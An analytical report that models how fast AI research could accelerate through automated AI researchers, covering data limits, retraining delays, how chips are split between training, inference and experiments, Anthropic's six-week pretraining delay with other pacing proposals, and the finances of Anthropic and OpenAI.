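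Patel and Han ran an experiment of this kind. They combined seven training methods, from GPT-2's to that of the open model OLMo 2, with seven datasets from the same years, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per run. At the largest size, the newest data made training 12 times as efficient as the oldest, while the newest method made it 3.7 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, data supplied about two-thirds of the gain. Together, newer data and methods raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two would give.

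That supports Millidge for small models, but the result may not carry over to large ones. Patel and Han note that many improved methods were valuable because they kept large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that doesn't show up in small runs. Careful filtering of data may also matter less in large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text. Tillman cites a study in which not filtering at all worked best with enough compute. If so, a frontier company would gain less from this kind of data work than the experiment suggests.

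Filtering also has a limit, because most of the newer datasets are selected from the same fixed collection of web pages. Companies now pay experts to write examples and build practice tasks for reinforcement learning, which the experiment did not cover. These sources can grow, and AI systems could help produce them. Ho suggests that better practice tasks alone might be enough for an explosion, though he does not know how much progress they could produce.

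Forethought argues that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. Having too little data matters least, because more efficient algorithms need less data as well as less compute to reach the same capability, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments.

Data quality is harder to improve once AI systems outperform the skilled people whose knowledge companies now collect. The systems then have to create better examples themselves, perhaps by thinking about each problem for much longer. This can work because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. But creating the examples takes compute, so easing part of the data shortage would compete with other uses of the same fixed stock of chips.

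New methods invented by AI systems pose a further problem. Current models are good at working with the Transformer partly because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about it. A method that an AI system invented last week would have no such material, and today's models need many examples to learn something properly. The AI systems would have to generate the examples or find a way to learn from fewer. Forethought calls this extra work a "paradigm tax".

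Forethought mainly argues that data problems make every step harder by about the same proportion. If successive generations of AI would otherwise take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and data problems made each take 50% longer, they would take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months. Each generation would still arrive faster than the last. Forethought would be surprised if these problems made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

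The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the burden staying constant. If the burden grew by a third with each generation, every generation would take as long as the first and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought has no direct measurement of how the burden would change. It notes that data in many fields is already close to the level of top experts. If software progress in those fields has not slowed, it argues, the effect of passing that level is probably small. It is less confident about the period before an explosion, when a lack of data on research work could significantly delay full automation.

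### How long does each turn of the loop take?

A new training algorithm does not make the AI researchers more capable until the company has trained a model with it. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that a frontier training run takes about three months. If runs stayed that long and each had to finish before the next began, the company could train only about four generations of AI researchers a year.

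However, better algorithms can shorten the runs. When efficiency doubles, a company can train an equally capable model on the same chips in half the time. Forethought estimates that, without retraining, software would have to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubled. With retraining, the company needs a sixth doubling, which it uses to halve the length of its runs, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The proportional delay is larger when progress would otherwise accelerate faster. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, the company needs two.

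A simple simulation gives a longer delay because it begins with long training runs, whereas the first estimate assumes that companies have been shortening them as progress sped up. The simulation starts when AI has just taken over all the research, and ends when the equations make software infinitely good, which real software would never become. With typical values, this takes five months if every improvement takes effect immediately. With retraining, it takes 10 months if the first run lasts 30 days and 16 months if it lasts 100 days.

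Epoch AI found that frontier training runs had grown about 1.4-fold longer each year since 2020, but expected this growth to stop around 2027, when runs reach about nine months. A longer run uses more compute, but it also means using older algorithms and chips. If efficiency grows at a continuous rate *g*, the amount of training achieved by a run of length *L* that ends on a given date is proportional to *L* × e^(−*gL*), which is greatest when *L* = 1/*g*. With algorithms improving threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, the best length is 8.6 months, the same as Epoch's estimate.

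The faster algorithms improve, the shorter the best training run. With fixed chips, the formula gives a best length of about five months if algorithms improve tenfold a year and about two and a half months if they improve a hundredfold. Companies would have good reason to shorten their runs during an intelligence explosion, as Forethought's first estimate assumes.

But a shorter run on the same chips also uses less compute, which is a problem if the best algorithms need large runs. If the hypothetical laboratory halved the length of its final run, *T* would fall from 10 to 5, and in the extreme case its ceiling would fall from 100 to 25. Forethought assumes that efficiency gains are equally useful in runs of any size, so its estimates leave out this conflict.

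A company can improve an existing model without waiting to train a new one from scratch, by giving it better tools or instructions, running it more efficiently, or training it further. Research can also continue while the next model trains. Forethought thinks that large enough gains between major runs could make a very fast explosion possible without full retraining.

Other delays do not shrink when training becomes more efficient. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026), Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to strengthen safety and security. A six-week delay matters little to a company that trains one new generation a year. But if every generation needed one, no company could train more than eight or nine a year, even if the training itself took no time.

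## What split of the chips would make progress fastest?

A company can speed up progress by training models for longer, running more experiments or running more AI researchers, but with a fixed stock of chips, doing more of one means doing less of another. Progress is fastest when moving a chip from one use to another would no longer speed it up. The two main trade-offs are between training models and running them, and between running AI researchers and running experiments.

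### Training a model or running it

A company can often get answers of the same quality either by putting more compute into training, or by training less and using more compute each time someone uses the model, for example by generating many answers and choosing the best. Which mix uses the least compute overall depends on how much of one kind it takes to replace a given amount of the other.

Let *T* be the compute that goes into training a model and *I* the compute that goes into running it over its lifetime. Suppose that raising *T* by β orders of magnitude (powers of ten) allows *I* to fall by α orders of magnitude with no loss of quality. A very small step in that direction raises training costs in proportion to β × *T* and lowers running costs in proportion to α × *I*. While the saving is larger than the cost, the company should train more. The total is lowest when the two are equal:

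β × *T* = α × *I*, so training's share of the total = α / (α + β)

If training a model with ten times as much computing power means it needs only a tenth as much to run, α and β are equal and the company should split its computing power equally between training and running. If about three times as much training is enough for the same saving, the company should use two-thirds of its computing power for training and one-third for running.

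The hypothetical laboratory uses 10 units of computing power on its final training run and 45 on running models, 40 of them for customers and 5 for its own AI researchers. If the trade-off is equal, doubling the final run to 20 units halves the computing power needed to run models to 22.5 units, which frees a net 12.5 units without making answers worse. If training has the stronger effect, the same doubling cuts the power needed to run models to about 11 units and frees a net of nearly 24. Either way, one doubling brings the laboratory close to the mix that uses the least computing power, and it could use the freed chips for experiments. However, it would first have to find the extra 10 units, because the savings begin only once the new model is in use.

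Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* derived this rule in 2024 and concluded that AI companies should spend roughly similar amounts on the two. Its estimates of the trade-off come from a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson, which collected the techniques known at the time. The table gives the widest range over which each technique worked. The last column applies the formula to that whole range, which is a rough approximation because the best split depends on the exchange rate at a company's current position.

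| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in running compute | Training's share at lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16× | 5× | 37% |
| Tree search, used by game-playing programs | 40× | 40× | 50% |
| Pruning (removing less useful parts of a network) | about 10× | about 10× | about 50% |
| Many attempts, cheap to check | 1,000× | 1,000,000× | 67% |
| Many attempts, expensive to check | 10× | 28× | 59% |

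All of these shares are fairly close to a half. One kind of spending would be ten times the other only if α were ten times β or a tenth of it, and the ratios for the techniques in the table are far from either.

OpenAI split its spending less evenly in 2024, with about $500 million going to final training runs and about $2 billion to serving customers. That one-to-four ratio would be the cheapest mix only if cutting running costs tenfold took 10,000 times as much training. OpenAI may have already used up the cheap ways to cut running costs, or it may not have foreseen how many people would use its models. Epoch AI acknowledges that its formula assumes perfect foresight about demand. The spending on serving also covered older models, which OpenAI had paid to train in earlier years.

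These estimates are now mainly of historical interest. The 2023 study had no figure for chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Reasoning models have since made this standard, and they use far more compute per answer. If longer reasoning improves answers more than the older techniques did, a company needs more training to make up for a given cut in the compute used to run the model, so β rises relative to α and the most efficient mix shifts towards running. Reasoning models also need a lot of reinforcement learning, which counts as training although much of its compute is used to generate answers.

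The formula does not depend on any particular technique or on how often a company replaces its models. If each model stays in use for three months instead of a year, the training run and the running costs both shrink, but the best shares remain the same. However, the formula only minimises the cost of reaching a given quality. It does not show how many of the saved chips should go to finding the next algorithm, which a company also needs to make progress.

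### AI researchers or experiments

For research itself, the main choice is between internal inference, which runs the AI researchers, and experiments, which test their ideas. Under the Cobb–Douglas assumption, the best split is easy to find and never changes. Let *E* be experimental compute, *K* internal inference and *q* the amount of useful work the AI researchers do per chip. Leaving out human staff, research output is

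*R* = *E*^a × (*qK*)^b

where a and b are constants. The best share for internal inference is b / (a + b). Better AI researchers raise *q*, but this multiplies output by the same factor, *q*^b, whatever the split, so it cannot make one split better than another. In the hypothetical laboratory, with exponents of 0.9 and 0.1, the best use of its 50 units is 45 for experiments and 5 for AI researchers. If the AI researchers become ten times as productive, research speeds up by 26%, and 45 and 5 is still the best split.

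The exponents are uncertain, however. Ho and Whitfill gave experiments two-thirds of the weight and labour one-third. If AI did all the labour, the best split for the laboratory would be about 33 units for experiments and 17 for AI researchers, which would produce 22% more research than its present split. Splits near this one would do almost as well, because moving chips from one input to the other would gain almost as much research as it lost. Giving AI researchers a fifth of the 50 units would produce about 5% less research than the best split, and giving them half would produce about 6% less.

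A fifth of research compute looks implausibly high for running AI researchers, because it would run so many that each would have little compute for experiments. If experiments use the rest, each AI researcher has only four times as much compute for its experiments as it uses for its own thinking. If one H100 could run ten AI researchers, each would have less than half a chip to experiment on. By comparison, OpenAI had about 900,000 H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2025, so if it had 1,000 human researchers, each had hundreds of chips. When better algorithms mean that each AI researcher needs less compute to run, the same fifth runs more of them, and each has a smaller share of the chips for experiments.

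Davidson replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. This reply is strongest for experiments that run an existing model or train it a little further, because the computing power they need falls as fast as the computing power needed to run AI researchers. For experiments that train a model from scratch, it probably falls more slowly. A company could also use its gains to run smarter AI researchers instead of more of them, which would leave each with as many chips as before.

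The reply is convincing for a moderate increase in AI labour. It is weaker for a thousandfold increase, because nobody knows whether exponents that describe today's research would still apply. If experiments and AI researchers are complements, they would not, and the best split would change as the AI researchers improved. The condition for the best split in the constant-elasticity-of-substitution formula is

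*K*/*E* = (*K*₀/*E*₀) × *q*^(ρσ)

where *K*₀ and *E*₀ are today's amounts, *q* is measured relative to today and σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative the last term shrinks as *q* grows, so chips should move from the AI researchers to experiments. When ρ is positive they should move the other way. The table applies this to the laboratory's 50 units, starting from 5 for AI researchers in every case. Each later column gives the new best number and, in brackets, the resulting speed of research.

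| How the inputs combine | Best number of units today | AI researchers 10 times as productive | AI researchers 1,000 times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict complements | 5 | 0.6 (1.1×) | 0.006 (1.1×) |
| Complements, ρ = −0.4 | 5 | 2.7 (1.2×) | 0.8 (1.4×) |
| Cobb–Douglas, ρ = 0 | 5 | 5 (1.3×) | 5 (2.0×) |
| Substitutes, ρ = 0.4 | 5 | 17 (1.6×) | 46 (36×) |

If the inputs are complements, giving AI researchers fewer chips is the right choice once they become a thousand times better, because the laboratory already has more ideas than it can test and a chip does more good running another test. But experiments already had 45 of the 50 units, so the laboratory can raise its experimental compute by at most 11%, and under strict complements research also speeds up by at most 11%. If better algorithms reduced the compute needed for experiments as fast as the compute needed for AI researchers,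 the split would stay the same in every row and research would speed up much more.

If a company is choosing well, the direction in which its split moves is therefore some evidence about ρ. The 100-fold rise in coding agents' share of OpenAI's research compute is only weak evidence that agents and experiments are substitutes, because a company catching up on a new tool would have raised its share under almost any formula. Agents could also be a substitute for staff but a complement to experiments. Their share would then rise while they took over people's work and fall afterwards, as the supply of experiments became the main limit.

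### What share would make the loop sustain itself?

The split also bears on whether research can accelerate without more chips. The spending method of Cunningham and colleagues puts the response of research effort to AI capability at γ × *S*. Here *S* is internal inference's share of all research spending, and γ, between about 0.15 and 0.3, is the proportion of extra AI researchers that one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth. With capability's response to efficiency at 6.5, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

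return to research × γ × *S* × 6.5 > 1

and the share has to exceed 1 / (6.5 × γ × return to research). They do not calculate this threshold themselves. The table does so for several values of the return.

| Return to research | Required share if γ = 0.15 | Required share if γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | impossible | 64% |
| 1.0 | impossible (103%) | 51% |
| 1.5 | 68% | 34% |
| 2.1 | 49% | 24% |

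The 4% of research compute estimated earlier for OpenAI's coding agents is far below all of these thresholds.

The threshold is a share of all research spending, including salaries, so it is harder to reach than the same share of chips alone. Suppose the laboratory's staff cost as much as 25 units of compute, which is a third of a research budget of 75 units that excludes the final training run. For a return of 1 and a γ of 0.3, the required share of 51% is then about 38 of the 50 units of compute, leaving only about 12 for experiments, compared with 45 now. If AI had replaced the staff entirely, the threshold would fall to about 26 units.

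Because the cost-share rule assumes that the company has chosen the best split, the condition is that the best split gives AI researchers half the budget. With Ho and Whitfill's weights, it would give them a third, even after AI had taken over all the labour. At γ = 0.3, the strength of the loop would then be 0.65 times the return to research, so the return would have to exceed about 1.5 for the loop to cross the threshold. If AI labour and experiments are complements, the best share for AI researchers also falls as they improve. A laboratory that had just crossed the threshold would drop back below it, and its acceleration would be one of the temporary growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

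The weakest number in this calculation is γ. It combines results from the 2023 study of training and running used for the estimates above with those from a separate study that used different tasks and models. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting estimate out of date. A higher γ would lower the threshold in proportion. At γ = 0.6 and a return of 1, a share of 26% would be enough. A share of 4% would be enough only if γ were about 3.8, meaning that one point on the index would be worth nearly 50 times as many AI researchers.

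The formula also counts better models only as extra labour. If they also design more informative experiments, as the TasteVal results suggest, the loop could sustain itself with a smaller share. Models that need less compute to run would help too, because the same chips would then support more AI researchers.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Companies rarely announce a cut to one use of their chips, but Anthropic did when it postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of a final training run. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), disclosed the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, along with proposals for slowing AI development. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced the passage on the delay in *Amodei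 Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expects it to matter much less. Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the group's model. He thought this estimate was slightly too low.

The effect is so small partly because final training runs use few of the chips. If Anthropic gives them a tenth of its research compute, as OpenAI did in 2024, stopping them for six weeks frees about four days' worth of research compute for other uses.

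Research continues during the delay, so the postponed run starts with better algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, six weeks of progress makes training about 13% more efficient. A three-month run could then reach the same capability about 11 days sooner, making the model about 31 days late instead of 42. At tenfold a year, it would be about 21 days late. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes this effect for a related proposal, a limit on how good pretraining may get. Unless algorithmic research slows too, unused discoveries accumulate, and a company can catch up quickly once the limit is lifted.

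A late model does not stop research either, because Anthropic's AI researchers keep working with the previous one. The company loses only the extra work the new model would have done. If the new model would have raised research effort by 10%, a 31-day delay loses about three days of progress. That is close to the AI Futures Project's figure, though the group uses a more complicated calculation. A new generation might raise research effort by more than 10%. At the 3% per point derived earlier from staff reports and salary costs, a model five points better would raise it by 16%, and the delay would lose about four days. If the full 9% per point applied to all research, the loss would be about 11 days.

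Later stages of training have also made models better. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. Stopping pretraining for six weeks in those years would have slowed progress very little. It would probably slow progress more now, since OpenAI's pretraining has improved a great deal from GPT-5.3 onwards. Larsen and colleagues still think it plausible that today's pretrained models are good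 enough for later training alone to produce an AI that can do all AI research.

Some of the freed chips would probably go to later stages of training. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. In that case, the delay would change the split less than the announcement implies. Lorica reports that Anthropic considers it a weakness of pretraining limits that they encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning and to use the time to find better training methods.

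Experiments are another likely use for the chips freed by the pause. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged in a note that smaller-scale research was continuing. If the hypothetical laboratory moved the 10 units of its final run to experiments for six weeks, experimental compute would rise by 22% and, with an elasticity of 0.9, research would rise by about 20%. That would add eight days of research, more than the AI Futures Project thinks is lost to the delay. Anthropic could also have used the chips to serve customers, since it has told investors that demand exceeds its compute.

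Amodei thinks the continuing research offsets some of the delay, but by no means all of it. This is hard to reconcile with an estimate of two to three days, unless the two claims are about different things. A company that releases a model a month late can lose much of its lead over competitors, even if the date at which AI becomes dangerous hardly moves. Amodei may also have had in mind the effect of reassigning staff, which is separate from the use of chips. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees.

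Outsiders can do little to check how large the cut was. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts, and that the company's October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month". A false statement there would have carried legal risk, which is a fairly good reason to believe the delay is real, but the disclosure doesn't show what the chips were used for instead.

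Other ways of slowing research have much larger estimated effects. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and proposed that the law require all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of such waits. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimated the effect of capping the share of compute that companies may use for capabilities research.

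| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | about a year |

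The estimates all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they are not independent, and they refer to different milestones. Their differences in size still make sense. A 14-day wait is shorter than Anthropic's six-week delay, but it applies to every new model, so it slows each round of self-improvement. The cap reduces experiments, internal inference and final training runs, and a company cannot get around it by moving chips among the three.

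Even the cap delays progress less than its size might suggest. Larsen and Dean's illustrative company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research, so the cap cuts that compute more than fourfold. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a general reason why large cuts cause relatively short delays: each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. If a company's chips triple every year, a fourfold cut sets its research compute back by about 15 months.

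## How much must a company serve customers to stay solvent?

A company that wants more chips for research can use some of those that serve its customers. In the hypothetical laboratory, customers use 40 of the 100 units, four times as many as the final training run. But the revenue from those 40 units pays for the other 60. If the managers cut the customers' share too far, the laboratory will be unable to pay its bills and will lose its research chips.

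### Earning money or improving software

In the note *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, Ben Hoffman worked out an early version of this trade-off for an AI that has to fund itself. The AI's intelligence depends on its hardware and on its software, which only it can improve. It divides its effort between paid work to buy hardware and work on its own software, and Hoffman asked which division raises its intelligence fastest.

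Suppose intelligence rises with *S*^a × *H*^b, where *S* is the quality of the software, *H* is the amount of hardware, and a and b measure how much each one matters. The best share of effort to spend on software is then

a / (a + b)

If software and hardware matter equally, the AI should spend exactly half its effort working for money. The price of hardware doesn't change this share. When hardware gets cheaper, an hour of paid work buys more of it, but the AI also already owns more, so each extra unit adds proportionally less, which cancels the gain.

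In this model, even an AI that is very good at improving itself keeps working for customers, so its progress depends partly on the rest of the economy. A loan can buy hardware but not better algorithms, so an AI that borrows can shift its own effort from paid work towards software. In the equal case, it does no paid work once borrowed money makes up half of everything it invests.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each raised more than $100 billion from investors, so they too can do more research than their customers pay for. But in Hoffman's model, the loans have no repayment deadline, and the AI can sell any amount of work at the same price. A real company may run out of customers willing to pay that price.

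### The cash constraint

A real company has to be able to pay its bills in every period, which means that

cash in hand + revenue from serving + new finance ≥ chips + staff and other costs + fixed commitments

Here "chips" means computing power that the company can still decide not to buy, and "fixed commitments" means payments it has already promised, mostly for more computing power. Cash and new financing let the company spend more than it earns for a while.

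The constraint also gives the smallest share of its computing power that a company can use for paying customers. Let *C* be its whole compute bill, *W* its staff and other costs, *F* the money it takes from savings or investors, and *m* the revenue, after sales costs, from each dollar of compute it uses for paying customers. The share has to be at least

(*C* + *W* − *F*) / (*m* × *C*)

Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show revenue of $16.3 billion and compute spending of $8.95 billion, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) puts its sales and marketing costs at $3.2 billion, including fees to cloud companies for reselling Claude. Subtracting those costs from revenue leaves about $13.1 billion, or $5.50 for each dollar of compute that served paying customers. Anthropic's other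 costs, including all compute, came to about $13.8 billion.

Without savings or investors, Anthropic would have needed to use 28% of its compute for paying customers. It used at most 27% and made an operating loss of $693 million.

According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic kept 12 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2025, compared with 85 cents in the first half of 2026. At the 2025 margin, the company would have lost money even if it had used every chip to serve customers and sold all of the output.

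Anthropic's reported net loss for the first half of 2026 was far larger, at $80.7 billion, but it is a poor measure of solvency. Most of it, $72.4 billion, came from convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) and similar instruments. These became more valuable as Anthropic did, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss although no money leaves the company. Anthropic's cash flow for the half-year was positive, at $3.9 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At the end of June, the company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, most of the $141 billion it had raised.

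Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter, but it made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million in the second. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) attributes the loss to a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme and to a shortage of chips. Demand exceeded the company's capacity, so it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts.

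### Payments due whether or not the chips are used

Anthropic usually avoids those prices by booking capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but its spending commitments grow as a result. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports commitments of about $895 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Around $70 billion of that is due within a year, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate.

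Many of the contracts require payment even if the chips sit idle. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) reports that a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus listed $518 billion of commitments, about 80% of which the company could not cancel or had to pay regardless of use. For example, Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036 and can leave early only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract.

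Other contracts are less binding. The agreement with SpaceX's AI unit could cost up to $120.5 billion, but Anthropic can end it on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Nscale, a cloud company, bills only for capacity it has delivered. Anthropic would therefore owe less than the $895 billion total if it decided to shrink, though giving up chips would also reduce its research.

*7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, by Sri Muppidi and Lauren Hirsch, reports that many of the company's customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time, and that five customers supply about a quarter of its revenue.

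In a podcast early in 2026, Amodei described the danger of ordering too many chips. If he misjudged growth by a year, he said, or if revenue grew fivefold instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt". Suppose a company has $10 billion in revenue, expects ten times as much next year and orders $80 billion of chips. If revenue grows only fivefold, it will have $50 billion to pay an $80 billion bill. A company that orders too few chips has to turn customers away or pay high prices like those Anthropic paid in the third quarter.

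Anthropic's savings now give it more room for error than Amodei's remark suggests. Suppose its revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. If sales costs took the same fraction of revenue as in the first half, about $55 billion would remain. The company would have $70 billion of commitments in the first year and roughly $10 billion of staff and other cash costs, leaving it $25 billion short.

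The gap would grow after the first year. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. With staff costs included, the company would then be about $58 billion short each year. Its June funds would last nearly three years in total, and the $81 billion from its November share sale would add more than another year. New commitments would shorten both periods.

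To cover its costs at that stage without using savings, Anthropic would need about $140 billion of revenue a year, twice its third-quarter rate. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) gives a higher figure, hundreds of billions, which is reasonable because there are other deals besides these five. Anthropic forecasts revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026).

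### OpenAI's finances

OpenAI is much further from breaking even. In the third quarter of 2026, it had about $10 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, as Berber Jin reported in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. The table's figures for OpenAI's funds and commitments come from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The last row is this report's calculation.

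| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Operating costs | $17.5 billion | about $21 billion |
| Funds | $131.7 billion (June) | more than $130 billion (September) |
| Future commitments | about $895 billion | about $750 billion |
| Quarters of costs that the funds would cover without revenue | 7.5 | about 6 |

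Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures are not quite comparable. According to the Russian article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. But this accounting difference cannot explain much of the gap between their losses, because Anthropic also records the fees it pays on those sales as a cost.

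OpenAI would need about twice its revenue to cover its third-quarter costs. In 2025 it used about half of its compute to serve customers. If that is still true, to break even it would have to use all its compute for customers and sell all the output at today's prices, leaving nothing for research. So OpenAI can do research on its present scale only because investors fund it.

In April, Mint's *OpenAI Misses Key Revenue, User Targets in High-Stakes Sprint Toward IPO* reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told colleagues the company might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue grew too slowly. OpenAI had just raised $122 billion and expected to spend it within three years, even if it met ambitious revenue targets. Friar and Sam Altman, the chief executive, said in a joint statement that they agreed on buying as much compute as possible.

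OpenAI's revenue surged after it released GPT-6 in September, but its next model, GPT-6.2, had a weaker reception. At the end of November, annualised revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast. If its $750 billion of commitments came due evenly over the next four years, OpenAI would owe nearly $190 billion a year. At third-quarter losses, its funds would last about three years, but its losses will probably grow unless revenue rises along with these payments.

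### Lenders and suppliers carry part of the risk

Companies can also get chips without paying for them up front. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic obtained more than a gigawatt of TPUs, which are Google-designed AI chips. A company created for the deal borrows $34.5 billion from investors, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent repays the loans.

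If Anthropic stops paying, the chipmaker Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. Broadcom then covers any remaining shortfall on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. Broadcom offers this support because it sells more chips when Anthropic can finance them. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without this support.

The interest rates give some idea of what Broadcom's promise is worth. Most of the debt it supports pays 5.75%, and the unsupported debt pays 8.5%. On the $24 billion that pays the lower rate, the difference is $660 million a year. Epoch AI treats the gap as an upper limit on the promise's value, because the unsupported lenders are also last in line for repayment.

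Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres that Fluidstack, an infrastructure company, will rent for Anthropic's use. Google promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

Anthropic announced this expansion in November 2025, when it had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue, and lenders agreed to much of the debt before its revenue rose sharply. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Later deals support that view, including another chip financing, worth $63 billion, that Broadcom announced in October.

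But the guarantees protect the lenders, not Anthropic's research. Anthropic still owes rent every month, and Broadcom can take the chips away if Anthropic defaults. This kind of finance replaces one large payment with five years of smaller ones, so a company can more easily get chips before it has the revenue to pay for them. Afterwards, it depends more on customers to keep up the payments.

Anthropic's backers also depend on demand for AI. The investor Michael Burry points out that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, lend to it, supply its chips and resell its models, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Flags Complex Circular Financing Webs With Anthropic's Compute Liabilities*. They provided about $41 billion of the roughly $141 billion it had raised. Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani* (2026) reports that seven chip and cloud companies,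 including Google and Broadcom, also agreed to buy $26 billion of shares alongside the November offering. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic would need more help just as these backers were losing business.

Investors have so far become more selective about AI companies, but they are still funding them. In October, some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week as markets grew uneasy about borrowing for AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). Anthropic still completed a record share sale a few weeks later. OpenAI reduced the size of its latest funding round, and news of its stalled revenue contributed to a fall in technology shares in early December, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*.

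### Cheaper serving, thinner margins

Better software could also loosen the constraint by letting a company serve the same customers with fewer chips. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote and optimised its own low-level code for running on chips. Together with related improvements, this reduced the cost of serving by 20%.

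GPT-5.6 Sol also improved its own speculative decoding, a technique in which a small draft model predicts the next few words and the main model checks them all at once. It designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model, then launched and monitored the draft model's training. This raised the efficiency of text generation by more than 15%.

In the hypothetical laboratory, a 20% cut would reduce serving from 40 units to 32 and raise research compute from 60 to 68. If the 15% gain were added, serving would need only about 28 units and research would have 72, a fifth more than the original 60. With an elasticity of two-thirds, research would go about 13% faster.

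The laboratory frees those chips only if it can keep its prices up. If competition also forces prices down by 20%, the laboratory has to sell 25% more work to earn the same revenue. Each task takes 20% fewer chips, so serving customers still takes 40 units and no chips are freed for research.

Anthropic seems to have passed much of its recent savings on to customers. It said that Opus 5.5, released in September, cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through lower prices and better efficiency, while preserving its margins. Anthropic therefore needs about as much compute as before to earn each dollar, but the cut may still be good business because cheaper models attract more work.

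Much therefore depends on whether companies can keep their margins. Pessimists argue that customers can switch easily between AI models and that rivals can copy much of a leading model's ability by training on its outputs. If several models are good enough for a job, customers choose the cheapest, and prices fall towards the cost of running them. Revenue would then pay for serving customers and leave little or nothing for research.

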